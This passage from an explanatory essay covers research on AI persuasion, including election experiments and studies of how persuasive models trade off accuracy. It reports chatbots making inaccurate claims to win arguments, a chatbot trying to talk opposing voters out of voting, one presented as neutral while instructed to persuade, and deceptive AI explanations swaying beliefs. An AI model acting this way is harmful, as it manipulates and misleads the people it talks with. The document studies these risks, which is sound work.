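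"Easy to check" also has a narrow meaning here. The voter can confirm that the two facts she has heard make the subsidy as likely as not to pay off, but not whether a third fact would reverse the conclusion. The model also assumes she knows the probability of every possibility, which no real voter does. Wojtowicz presents the theorem as a clue to why people are open to persuasion and does not test it on anyone. In the original stadium conversation, the voter's difficulty may have been simpler. She missed a single objection, that families would have spent the money elsewhere, and a computer with a list of facts could find it very quickly by trying them one by one. She had no list, and the psychology of inarticulate judgement probably explains more of her silence than complexity theory does.

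### Worst cases and everyday cases

NP-hardness concerns the worst cases. If no fast general method exists, some persuasion problems must take very long to solve, but most could still be easy. Finding the shortest round trip through a set of places is also NP-hard, yet Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes how researchers found the shortest tour of 24,978 places in Sweden and proved it was the shortest. The computation took the equivalent of about 85 years on a single machine.

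Wojtowicz gives cherry-picking as an example of easy persuasion. Suppose a promoter has job figures from 50 cities and wants people to think that the average stadium creates jobs. He can rank the cities and report the top eight without testing combinations, because a good figure from one city helps his case whichever others he reports. Much political argument probably works this way, and the theorem does not show that this kind of persuasion is hard.

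A speaker also doesn't always need the best possible message. A campaign that wants to gain two points can stop at the first message that gains them. *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence* (2020) proves that in a related model even finding a message close to the best is NP-hard, but this too is a worst-case result.

The result also depends on P being different from NP. Most computer scientists believe this, but Eurasia Review noted in December 2026 that the question was still open. If P and NP were the same, there would be a fast method for finding persuasive selections of facts.

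One of Wojtowicz's statements now needs a correction. The paper says that the computation needed to find a message can grow exponentially with the number of facts, which is a stronger claim than NP-hardness. A separate conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis, held that a standard NP problem called 3-SAT requires exponential time in the worst case. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted it. Aaronson (2026) reported in *Podcast about the Topic* that the running time of the model's method grows roughly like exp(n/√log n), where n is the number of variables. The speedup is modest, since √log n is only about 2.6 when n is 1,000. Russell Impagliazzo, who helped formulate the hypothesis, expected almost no one outside the field to see immediate consequences, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026).

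Wojtowicz thinks law, advertising and politics employ so many skilled people partly because the search is hard, and cites a 1995 estimate that persuasion accounts for a quarter of GDP. In the worst cases the search is hard for AI too, but AI can try far more combinations than a speechwriter can, at very little cost. Convincing arguments would then become common for both false and true conclusions.

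### Epistemic learned helplessness

The listener in Wojtowicz's model takes in each fact without asking why the speaker chose it. Real people can be more suspicious, and the blogger Scott Alexander thinks they often should be. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013, reposted 2019), he recalls a friend complaining that people lack the basic skill of believing arguments. Alexander agreed at first, then decided that most people would be much worse off with this skill. He says he could out-argue an uneducated person on most topics, until the person could reply only that everything fit together but was somehow wrong. He adds that other people could do the same to him.

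His example is Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history and claimed that Venus had once been a comet. Alexander read Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos* when young and found it obviously correct. The rebuttals seemed devastating until he read the replies, which seemed just as good, and this went on for several more rounds. He stopped going back and forth after reading other fringe authors, who all seemed to have proved their theories but contradicted one another. One traced Noah's flood to the fall of Atlantis, another to a change in the Earth's orbit. If five incompatible theories all seem proven to a reader, at least four of them are false, so seeming proven is weak evidence of truth in this field. Alexander now accepts what professors of archaeology say and doesn't let clever arguments about the Bronze Age change his mind.

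The name adapts the psychological term "learned helplessness", in which a person or animal stops trying after finding that nothing it does makes a difference. Alexander has stopped trying to evaluate arguments only in subjects that he knows little about and that attract deceptive reasoning. He sees the same caution in good doctors, who ignore exciting new studies until a long series of further studies and reviews has confirmed them.

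The essay rests on anecdotes, and it probably underrates how well listeners judge arguments they can check for themselves. In the experiments with card puzzles, people who had failed alone usually accepted the right answer after a group discussion. An amateur can check much less in an argument about ancient history or a city's stadium budget.

### How much a convincing argument should count

Alexander's reasoning has a simple form in probability theory. If false claims come with convincing arguments as often as true ones do, hearing a convincing argument is not evidence for or against the claim. The two rates usually differ, and the size of the difference determines how much the argument should change a listener's belief.

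In a made-up example, a listener considers 100 surprising claims. Twenty are true, so she starts out 20% confident in each. Convincing arguments exist for 90% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones, and she hears all of them. Then AI becomes able to produce convincing arguments for 80% of the false claims.

| | True claims with a convincing argument | False claims with a convincing argument | Chance that an argued claim is true |
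|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 18 of 20 | 24 of 80 | 18/42 = 43% |
| With AI | 18 of 20 | 64 of 80 | 18/82 = 22% |

Before AI, a convincing argument more than doubled her belief, but with AI it adds only two percentage points, even if the argument is word for word the same. If AI also found arguments for the remaining true claims, her belief would still be only 20 out of 84, or 24%.

She could try to make up for weak arguments by collecting more of them. If they were independent, two of the old kind would raise the probability that the claim is true above 50%, but she would need 12 of the new kind. Twelve arguments from one chatbot are not independent, so she would need even more. A claim with no convincing argument behind it also becomes harder to dismiss. Previously, only 2 of 58 such claims were true, or about 3%, compared with 2 of 18, or 11%, once AI has argued for most of the false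 ones.

*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a philosophy paper from Cambridge, predicts a similar loss on a much larger scale. It argues that AI will become far more persuasive than any human within our lifetimes, and that problems in training make it plausible that such systems will not be reliably truthful. If so, the spread of persuasive AI arguments would weaken people's justification for any belief they had formed through argument.

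Philosophers call this undercutting defeat. Suppose someone believes that a wall is red because it looks red, then learns that a red lamp is shining on it. The wall may still be red, but its appearance no longer gives her a reason to think so. Persuasive AI would have the same effect. A resident who learned that a chatbot could have argued just as well for the opposite view would have no new evidence about stadiums, but she would have much less reason to believe what it told her. The paper also warns of more motivated reasoning, in which people look for support for what they already want to believe. Someone who wants a stadium could always get a good argument for one from AI.

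How close AI is to the second row of the table depends partly on its instructions. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) found that models could promote falsehood as well as truth, but that telling OpenAI's GPT-4o to use only accurate information greatly reduced its power to increase belief in conspiracies. But MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which deceptive AI explanations changed people's beliefs more often than honest ones. If, say, 95% of false claims but only 90% of true ones had convincing arguments, hearing a convincing argument for a claim should lower a listener's belief in it from 20% to 19%.

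These figures assume that the listener can judge an argument only by how convincing it sounds. Suppose she also looks up the main fact in each argument, and every argument for a true claim passes while half of those for false claims fail. With AI, that leaves 18 true claims and 32 false ones, and her belief rises to 36%. This check would not have caught the mayor, because both of his facts were true. When a speaker selects true facts, she also needs to know what he left out, which is one reason for proposals to set one AI advocate against another.

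### What discounting costs

A listener who trusts arguments less also loses the benefit of the good ones. Suppose the stadium will not bring jobs, but the neighbour thinks there is only a 30% chance of that, and he will change his mind only if his estimate rises above 50%. At the old rates, a convincing argument would have raised it to 56% and corrected his mistake, but at the new rates it raises it only to 33%, so he still expects the jobs.

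Out of 100 claims that he considers 30% likely to be true, he now rejects 27 true ones that come with convincing arguments. He also avoids believing 56 false ones, so the caution is sensible on average. But he had the most to learn from the 27 true claims, because he would not have believed them without an argument.

Alexander accepts this drawback. He thinks people who still take arguments seriously are more likely to end up as terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but also that only they can discover that a basic, unquestioned belief is wrong. He points out that the usual defence, refusing to believe anything that sounds weird, protects whatever the people around the listener already think. Someone who grew up among believers in astrology, for example, would find it weird to hear that astrology doesn't work.

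## How far a conversation with a chatbot moves political views

In experiments, a chatbot can change political opinions in about eight minutes, but the size of the change depends heavily on the subject. Researchers found shifts of a few points in views of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, and much larger ones on a ballot measure about psychedelic drugs.

### Three elections and a ballot measure

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested chatbots during real election campaigns. In the first experiment, 2,306 Americans rated their preference from 0 (strongly for Harris) to 100 (strongly for Trump) in the months before the 2024 election. Half then chose the policy that mattered most to them, and the other half chose a personal quality, such as integrity or competence. All explained in writing why their choice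 mattered. A chatbot that combined GPT-4o with Perplexity's search model then argued for either Harris or Trump, chosen at random, over three rounds of messages. It had the participant's ratings and written answers and could look up facts online.

Afterwards, people who had talked with the pro-Trump system were 2.9 points closer to Trump than those who had talked with the pro-Harris system (95% margin of error about ±0.9 points). The published regression implies a gap of about 3.8 points when the conversation was about policy and 1.9 when it was about personality.

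The experiment had no neutral control group, so the gap combines one chatbot's pull towards Trump with the other's pull towards Harris. Each moved people by about 1.5 points on average. Likewise, in the later Canadian experiment, participants moved 4.6 points towards Mark Carney after talking with a chatbot that favoured him and 5.2 points towards Pierre Poilievre after talking with one that favoured Poilievre, which left the two groups about 10 points apart.

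| Contest | Models | People | Gap in preference (0 to 100) | Gap in stated vote (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US president, 2024 | GPT-4o with Perplexity | 2,306 | 2.9 | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
| Canadian federal election, 2025 | GPT, DeepSeek and Llama | 766 | 10.0 | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
| Polish president, 2025 | GPT and DeepSeek | 523 | 9.9 | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |

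The Canadian and Polish rows cover only people whose chatbot had the standard instructions. Other participants talked to chatbots with restrictions, such as a ban on using facts, and their results are relevant to why the conversations persuade people. Persuasion did not differ significantly between models in either country.

For the last column, Lin and colleagues asked people before and after the conversation how they would vote if the election were held that day. In the US, the share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after a pro-Harris conversation, and the share choosing Trump rose by 1.4 points after a pro-Trump one. In Canada, the gains were 5.0 points for Carney and 7.2 for Poilievre.

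These averages include people who already intended to vote for the chatbot's candidate and so could not switch to him. *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the researchers' published correspondence with the journal's referees, reports a gain of roughly 10 percentage points in Canada and Poland among people who did not support the candidate at first. So about one in ten of those voters changed sides in their questionnaire answers.

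The American system also encouraged its own candidate's supporters to vote and tried to talk the other side's supporters out of voting, for example by pointing out that a single vote would not decide the election. The encouragement raised people's stated likelihood of voting by about 2.5 points on a 100-point scale, while the discouragement had no detectable effect. In Canada and Poland, the researchers dropped the discouragement.

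The largest shifts came from Massachusetts, where 501 people discussed Question 4, a 2024 ballot measure to legalise and regulate some psychedelic drugs. The researchers sorted them by their initial support for it:

- Strong opponents, who started below 20 out of 100, talked either with a chatbot that argued for the measure or with a control chatbot that argued that cats are better than dogs. The first group ended 14.8 points more favourable. With only 99 people, the plausible range runs from 6 to 24 points.
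- Strong supporters, who started above 80, met the opposing case or the one for cats. The opposing case lowered their support by 5.6 points.
- Everyone in between met a chatbot that argued for or against the measure. The two groups ended 22.7 points apart, or about 11 points of pull in each direction.

Lin and colleagues suggest that the presidential race produced the smallest effect because Americans had already heard so much about Trump, and to a lesser extent about Harris, that a chatbot had little to add. If so, people in the other experiments moved further because they learned something new. But someone who has argued about Trump for years is also practiced at defending her opinion of him, whereas few people in Massachusetts can have had much practice defending a view on psychedelics. Ordinary learning and the gap between intuition and articulation could therefore each explain the difference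 between the contests.

### Chatbots against campaign videos

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (March 2026), by Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and Quan Le, compares chatbots with the advertisements that campaigns already buy, in two experiments with 19,145 people in total. In the first, in August 2025, some participants watched a short video in which a human advocate argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state tuition, the lower fee that state colleges charge residents. Others discussed the question with Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 or Grok 4.

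The researchers counted anyone who expressed any support for the policy as 1 and everyone else as 0. On this measure, the average effect was 0.203 for the chatbots and 0.135 for the video, so the chatbots added about 20 supporters per hundred people and the video added between 13 and 14. These figures are shares of people, whereas the election experiments measured preference points.

The second issue was whether to raise the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour, and the chatbots argued against the increase. Another group was supposed to watch a human make the same case but saw a blank page because of a technical fault. Chen, Kalla and Le moved these people into the control group and instead used the effect from an earlier study, in which people also recruited through Prolific had watched an advertisement of this kind in an almost identical survey. That effect was 0.097.

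The people in the earlier study differed somewhat from the new participants, so the researchers reweighted the old results, giving more weight to earlier participants who resembled the new ones. Suppose a video moves 15 in every hundred young people and 5 in every hundred older people. It would move 10 per hundred in a sample that is half young, but only 0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × 5 = 6 per hundred in a sample that is one-tenth young. In the real data, reweighting reduced the video's effect from 0.097 to 0.059, compared with 0.136 for the chatbots.

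This is a big reduction, given that the researchers describe the average differences between the two samples as small. The conclusion does not depend on the adjustment, because against the original figure of 0.097 the chatbots would still lead by about 4 people per hundred, slightly more than chance would usually produce. But the claim that they were more than twice as persuasive as the video on the minimum wage does depend on it. On immigration, the chatbots were about one and a half times as persuasive as the video. That result is more reliable because the researchers randomly assigned people from one sample to the video or the chatbot.

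Some of that advantage may come from quantity. The chatbot wrote 614 words in a typical conversation, while a speaker in a one-minute video says perhaps 150. The comparison is still fair for a campaign manager, who cares about the result rather than the word count, but it does not show that a chatbot is more persuasive than a person who has the same amount of time and can answer back. A written conversation with a skilled human is a closer test of that, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI was more persuasive there too.

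### Which models persuade most

Chen, Kalla and Le ran their second experiment in November 2025 with 6,157 people and mostly newer models. This time each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view. The table shows how many people per hundred each model moved to its side, compared with the control group.

| Company | August model | Immigration | Minimum wage | November model | Both issues |
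|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 15.9 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 | 14.1 | Gemini 3 | 14.7 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 19.0 | 11.7 | GPT-5 | 15.6 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 18.8 | 12.7 | Grok 4 | 11.8 |

Claude came first every time and Grok came last or nearly last. Most gaps between models ranked next to each other were too small to rule out chance. On the minimum wage in November, for example, Claude's 6-point lead over Grok was well outside the margin of error, but its lead of about 2 points over GPT-5 was not.

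The models' ranking also depends on the prompt. When the researchers just asked the November models to persuade, GPT-5 moved 20.4 people per hundred and Claude 17.4. When they told the models to rely on information, Claude rose to 20.3 and GPT-5 fell to 11.0. Claude ranks first when the two prompts are averaged, but a campaign that wrote its own prompt might find another model more persuasive.

All four models were more persuasive when arguing for the two policies than against them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 26.2 people per hundred towards the policies and 11.8 away from them. Both policies are associated with Democrats, so chatbots may be better at arguing for that side. It is also possible that people who started out opposed were easier to move. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because each participant's opinion determined which case they heard.

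Chen, Kalla and Le conclude that recent gains in general ability have made models substantially more persuasive. Their main evidence is a contrast with their earlier study, in which Claude 3.5 did about as well as human advertisements. The two experiments in their newer study show less of a trend. On the minimum wage, the average effect was 13.6 people per hundred in August and 13.9 in November. However, the audiences differed, since everyone in the November experiment initially disagreed with the chatbot.

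The petition study by Hackenburg and colleagues involved 14,779 British adults and used two models from 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also used older systems such as GPT-4.1 and Grok 4, so its large effect on petition signing can't be credited to the newest models alone. Companies have released stronger models since, and none of the figures given here measures their effects.

### What remains after a month

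A brief change of opinion matters little in an election. Lin and colleagues contacted their American participants again more than a month after the conversation, and 84% responded. By comparing each person's change in preference at the follow-up with their change straight after the conversation, the researchers estimated that 34% of the initial change had lasted. The estimate fell to 25% on the cautious assumption that everyone who did not respond had returned to their original view.

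This method also tracks changes that the chatbot did not cause. Someone already drifting towards Harris for his own reasons would probably show a change both times, and the calculation would count it as lasting persuasion. Lin and colleagues accept that the analysis is correlational, but think such drift is unlikely to explain the result because the first two ratings were only minutes apart.

It is safer to compare the pro-Trump and pro-Harris groups at the follow-up than to rely on individual changes. About 26% of the original gap between the groups remained, which is less than one point on the scale and could easily be chance. People who had heard the case for Harris were still 3 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for her, but the case for Trump no longer gave him an advantage in stated votes.

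Lin and colleagues showed in simulations that the safer test often misses real but fading effects, so its failure to find one is weak evidence that nothing lasted. Some of the effect probably survived, perhaps a quarter or a third, but the American data are not enough to establish the amount. In the British experiments published in *Science*, roughly 40% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. Chen, Kalla and Le measured opinions only straight after the conversation, so nobody knows how long their larger effects lasted.

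### What a survey experiment leaves uncertain

Because participants were randomly assigned, the conversations very likely caused the immediate changes. It is much less clear how large they would be in a real campaign. In their commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025), two of the *Nature* paper's referees, put the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. Yet in Chen, Kalla and Le's survey, a single video raised support for in-state tuition by more than 13 points.

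Part of this difference is real, since people change their minds about tuition fees more readily than about whom to vote for. But the survey also exaggerates the effect of any message. Participants watch the whole video because someone is paying them to, and they answer the question before they have time to forget it or hear a counterargument. The same conditions help a chatbot. The chatbot's effect was about one and a half times the video's, and that ratio may therefore be a better guide to a real campaign than the 20 points.

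The participants were also volunteers who had signed up for paid online surveys and agreed to talk with an AI. In the election experiments, people who trusted AI more moved further, and people who were more involved in politics moved less. A campaign would have to find opposing voters willing to talk with its chatbot. Suppose a million voters are evenly split, and 5% of the 500,000 on the other side agree to a conversation. If one in ten of those 25,000 switches, the campaign gains 2,500 votes and its rival loses as many, which changes the margin by half a percentage point. If only a third of the switches last until election day, the margin changes by less than 0.2 points, which could still decide a very close race.

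All participants knew they were talking with a machine, but not necessarily that it was meant to persuade them. Nature Asia (2025) describes participants in the *Nature* experiments as aware that the AI would try to persuade them, but the American instructions, which Lin and colleagues reproduce, described the AI as "neutral and non-judgemental" and the study as being about how humans and AI interact. The researchers explained only afterwards that they had instructed the AI to persuade. The results may therefore overstate what a chatbot with a party logo could achieve, and be closer to what a campaign could achieve with one that hid its purpose.

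People's answers on a questionnaire may also differ from what they do. Some participants may have moved the slider a little out of politeness, or because they guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Lin and colleagues told participants the truth before election day so that the experiment would not affect actual votes, and they therefore have no evidence about how anyone voted. In the petition study, however, people gave real signatures, so politeness is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

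Finally, each participant heard only one side. Vargiu and Nai point out that real campaigns are full of competing messages, any of which voters can ignore. If Carney's and Poilievre's parties had each reached the same voters with the chatbots from the Canadian experiment, the shifts of 4.6 and 5.2 points would have nearly cancelled out on average. They would not cancel out if one party had more money or a more willing audience. Even if the average barely moved, some voters would still change their views, since a voter who heard both cases might choose the better one.

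## What makes chatbots persuasive, and what it costs in accuracy

Chatbots tend to change opinions most when they fill a conversation with factual claims, but the instructions and training that make them more persuasive often make those claims less accurate. The best evidence comes from three British experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025. They collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, many of whom took part more than once, and tested 19 models on 707 political issues. They randomly varied the model, its training, its instructions and the information it was given about the listener to estimate how much each mattered.

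### What made the chatbots more persuasive

The table shows the effect before each change and what the change added, in points on the 0 to 100 opinion scale.

| Change | Effect before | Added effect |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message from it | 6.1 | +2.9 |
| Conversation with GPT-4.5 instead of a 200-word message from it | 6.9 | +3.6 |
| Ten times as much computation in training | 10.6 | +1.6 |
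| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 8.6 to 8.9 | +3.5 |
| Reward model added to open models | 7.3 | +2.3 |
| Reward model added to commercial models | 9.8 | +0.6 |
| Personal information about the listener | 8.5 | +0.4 |
| Prompt to rely on facts and evidence | 8.3 | +2.3 |

The preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues gives the same added effects, but its summary describes the findings as "contrary to popular concerns". The published summary omits that phrase and reports only that personalisation and model size had smaller effects. Both versions give GPT-4o's advantage in conversation as 41%, although 2.94 points is 48% of 6.1. A conversation lets people raise their own objections, but it also has room for much more material than a 200-word message, and this comparison can't show which mattered.

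Larger models were more persuasive on average. The researchers measured size by the computation used in training. The largest model, Grok-3, used more than 60,000 times as much as the smallest. Among open models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, a tenfold increase in computation added 1.8 points. Among commercial models it added 0.3 points, though the true figure could plausibly be from −1.2 to +1.9. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, although those two were probably much larger.

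That version also beat its predecessor from August 2024 by 3.5 points, slightly more than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computation. They attribute the gain to post-training, but this is an inference, because the sizes of both versions are outside estimates and OpenAI's training methods are not public.

The researchers' own post-training gives more direct evidence. Their reward model, a separate system that picks the most promising of several candidate replies, raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from 5.9 to 9.0 points. This 51% gain made it about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore run a highly persuasive model without the safeguards of a commercial service. Training open models to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations added only 0.3 points, which could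 be due to chance. The reward model also had little effect on commercial models, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

Personalisation mattered less than many people expected after claims that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had swayed voters in 2016 with targeted messages. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the listener's initial rating and written reasons, and in later experiments also gave them details such as age, education and party. This added 0.43 points on average, with a plausible range of 0.22 to 0.64, and no method of personalisation added more than one point. Personal details help a persuader only if different people respond to different arguments. If the promise of jobs is the most persuasive argument for a stadium for almost everyone, knowing a voter's age and party helps little. Chatbots without this information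 could still adapt to what people wrote during the conversation, so the 0.43 points measure only the additional effect of having it.

### Eight ways to argue

Each model received one of eight prompts. The basic prompt was to be as persuasive as possible, and the other seven described strategies from research on political persuasion. In the table, a claim is a checkable factual statement, and the last two columns compare each prompt with the basic one.

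| Prompt | Claims per conversation, third experiment | Difference in effect, third experiment | Difference in effect, all experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give facts and evidence | 21.8 | +2.8 | +2.3 |
| Argue as in a parliamentary debate | 12.8 | +1.2 | +1.3 |
| Choose freely among the strategies | 12.4 | +1.9 | +1.4 |
| Show that other people agree | 12.0 | −0.9 | 0.0 |
| Tell stories | 6.9 | −0.8 | 0.0 |
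| Basic prompt | 4.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Draw out the listener's views first | 2.4 | −3.5 | −1.5 |
| Appeal to the listener's moral values | 2.1 | −1.8 | −0.8 |

Prompting the chatbot to give facts and evidence was the most persuasive strategy overall. Deep canvassing, which starts by drawing out the listener's views, was the least persuasive, although it has worked for human canvassers on doorsteps. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that such strategies may be weak only when an AI uses them, for example because people think it has less empathy. Participants could also leave after two turns, so some may have left before a chatbot that began by listening had made much of a case.

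### Does each extra claim persuade?

The researchers call the number of checkable claims in a conversation its information density. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, with a plausible range of 0.23 to 0.38. At that rate, the eight figures in the stadium conversation would account for 2.4 points. The correlation between information density and persuasion was 0.77 (0.76 in the preprint), but its plausible range is wide, from 0.09 to 0.99, because there were only eight prompts.

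A broader analysis covered every combination of model, training, prompt and personalisation. Some combinations were much more persuasive than others. Information density accounted for 44% of that variation overall and 75% among commercial models.

These figures do not prove that the claims themselves persuaded people. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the prompts, but not the number of claims each model made. A prompt that asks for evidence may also make the replies longer, more confident or better organised, and any of these could change opinions.

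The rate of 0.3 points per claim also doesn't hold in some cases. The next table compares the prompt for facts and evidence with the average of the other seven prompts, for the four models in the third experiment.

| Model | Claims: other prompts → facts prompt | Persuasive effect | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 2.9 → 10.9 | 8.5 → 10.4 | 90% → 84% |
| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 10.5 → 15.5 | 82% → 72% |
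| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 9.4 → 27.8 | 11.8 → 15.4 | 78% → 62% |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 9.0 → 11.8 | 73% → 45% |

Grok-3 made 22 more claims with the facts prompt, which should have added 6.7 points but added only 2.8. With 35 claims in a conversation, it was no more persuasive than the newer GPT-4o was with nine. By contrast, the reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation to the open models' output, which should have added about 0.35 points but added 2.3. Most of that gain must have come from something other than the number of claims, such as which claims the system chose or how it worded them.

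How much people felt they had learned tracked persuasion more closely. After the conversation, participants rated their agreement with "I feel like I learned a lot". Across prompts, these ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with persuasion, close to the 0.87 in the later petition study. With the facts prompt, Grok-3 scored 75 out of 100 on this question, GPT-4.5 scored 79 and the newer GPT-4o scored 80, so Grok-3's extra claims did not make people feel better informed. But the ratings don't measure what people actually learned, and someone who has just changed her mind may conclude that she must have learned something.

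### How accuracy fell

Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 claims from the conversations. A version of the model with web search then rated each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). Two professional fact-checkers rated a sample of 198 messages, and their average scores correlated with the model's at 0.84.

The average score was 77, and 81% of claims scored above 50, the researchers' threshold for accuracy. This standard is lenient, because a claim only slightly more right than wrong passes. The ratings also varied between experiments. GPT-4.5's claims were 70% accurate in the second experiment and 81% in the third, so it is safer to compare models within one experiment than across experiments.

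The researchers then used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations that they expected to be most persuasive, given the model, prompt, training and personalisation. These moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. They contained 22.5 claims each, of which 30% were inaccurate, while the average conversation had 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. Multiplying these averages gives a rough idea of what each listener heard:

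| | Accurate claims | Inaccurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Average conversation | 4.7 | 0.9 |
| Most persuasive conversations | 15.8 | 6.8 |

The most persuasive conversations contained about three times as many accurate claims as usual, but more than seven times as many inaccurate ones. Perhaps a model that has to produce 20 or 30 facts on one subject soon runs out of accurate ones and begins to guess. The experiments did not test this explanation, but it fits the third experiment, in which all four models became less accurate when given the facts prompt.

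Commercial post-training may also have reduced accuracy. Without the reward model, the newer version of GPT-4o was 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the older one. In the second experiment, GPT-4.5 made more inaccurate claims than GPT-3.5, a model more than two years older. The researchers' own reward model reduced the open models' accuracy by only 2.2 percentage points.

However, more persuasive models are not always less accurate. Among the open models with identical training, a tenfold increase in computation raised the share of accurate claims by about 5 percentage points and made the models more persuasive. Training on successful conversations improved accuracy by 4.9 points without noticeably changing how persuasive the models were. A company could therefore make a chatbot more persuasive without making it less accurate, but it would have to measure both persuasiveness and accuracy.

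These inaccuracies matter for democracy as well as for the individual listener. Argyle writes in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary in *Science*, that voters can follow the better argument only if they have reliable information about many positions. A chatbot that argues for one side and gets three claims in ten wrong doesn't give them that information.

### Why the chatbot told to fabricate gained nothing

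Hackenburg and colleagues told one version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, to persuade with facts and evidence, and another to use fabricated information. The second version was 0.7 points less persuasive, a difference that could easily be chance. This suggests that false claims were not what made the chatbots persuasive.

The test was weak because the instruction hardly changed the model's accuracy. The share of accurate claims fell only from about 75% to 73%, or one more false claim in every 40. Conversations with the facts prompt in that experiment averaged about nine claims, so a listener would have heard an extra false claim in roughly one conversation out of four or five. Even if each extra false claim had moved the listener by two points, the average effect would have risen by less than half a point, and the margin of error was about one point either way. The result suggests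 that the model was already wrong so often that the instruction added little, and it does not show that lying fails to persuade.

Science News claims in the subheading of *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that AIs are "equally persuasive when they're telling the truth or lying". This experiment can't support that claim, because neither version consistently told the truth or consistently lied. The MIT Media Lab trial did compare honest and deceptive explanations, and the deceptive ones changed beliefs more often.

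Hackenburg and colleagues also compared all the conditions in each experiment and found that, after accounting for the total number of claims, more inaccurate claims did not go with more persuasion. In the third experiment, each accurate claim added 0.31 points and each inaccurate one about 0.01. In the second, the estimates were 0.49 points for an accurate claim and 0.14 for an inaccurate one, although that difference could be due to chance.

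The comparison is between models and prompts, so it doesn't show whether listeners could tell true claims from false ones. A model that gets its facts wrong may also argue badly in other ways. Grok-3 with the facts prompt, for example, made the least accurate claims in the third experiment and gained little persuasiveness from them, but its weak results may have nothing to do with listeners noticing its errors. The safest conclusion is the researchers' own, that the extra inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of persuasion than a cause of it.

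### Elections with and without facts

The election experiments had similar results. In Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues told some chatbots not to use facts or evidence, and these were less persuasive than chatbots with the standard instructions. The researchers also checked the conversations for 27 persuasion strategies, some taken from earlier research and others suggested by an OpenAI model. They concluded that the chatbots persuaded mainly with relevant facts and evidence and relied little on sophisticated psychological techniques.

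Banning facts is a crude test, however, because the ban may make a model worse at conversation in general, as Chen, Kalla and Le object in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. If a voter asks what a candidate's tax plan would cost and the chatbot won't give a figure, it may seem evasive or ignorant. She might then reject its argument for that reason, even if a figure would not have changed her mind.

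Lin and colleagues found that in all three countries, chatbots arguing for candidates on the right made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for candidates on the left, even though the chatbots had instructions to be truthful. Vargiu and Nai, quoted by Nature Asia, say that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in what the models "know". If a model has learned fewer accurate facts that favour one side, it may make inaccurate claims instead when asked to argue for that side.

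The less accurate chatbots were not clearly less persuasive. In Canada, the chatbot for Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader, moved people about as far as the one for Mark Carney. The comparison is loose, because the two candidates started with different levels of support and had different arguments in their favour. Still, it gives little reason to think that voters will penalise a chatbot for errors they can't easily detect.

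### When asking for facts backfires

Chen, Kalla and Le gave newer models the facts prompt that Hackenburg and colleagues had used, and it did not make the models more persuasive overall. On immigration, the facts prompt moved 19.6 people per hundred, compared with 21.0 for a plain request to persuade. On the minimum wage, the facts prompt moved 13.9 and the plain request moved 13.3. The results differed by model, and the table shows them in people per hundred, averaged across both issues.

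| Model | Date | Plain prompt | Facts prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | August 2025 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | August 2025 | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | August 2025 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November 2025 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | November 2025 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 10.4 | 13.7 |
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 20.4 | 11.0 |

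Chen, Kalla and Le conclude that the prompt helps Claude and Grok and hurts GPT. The evidence is stronger for the harm to GPT, which appeared in both experiments, and GPT-4.1's drop of 4.4 people per hundred is larger than chance would usually produce. Claude and Grok each gained less than one person per hundred in August and about three in November, when the margins of error were wide. Any of these gains could be due to chance.

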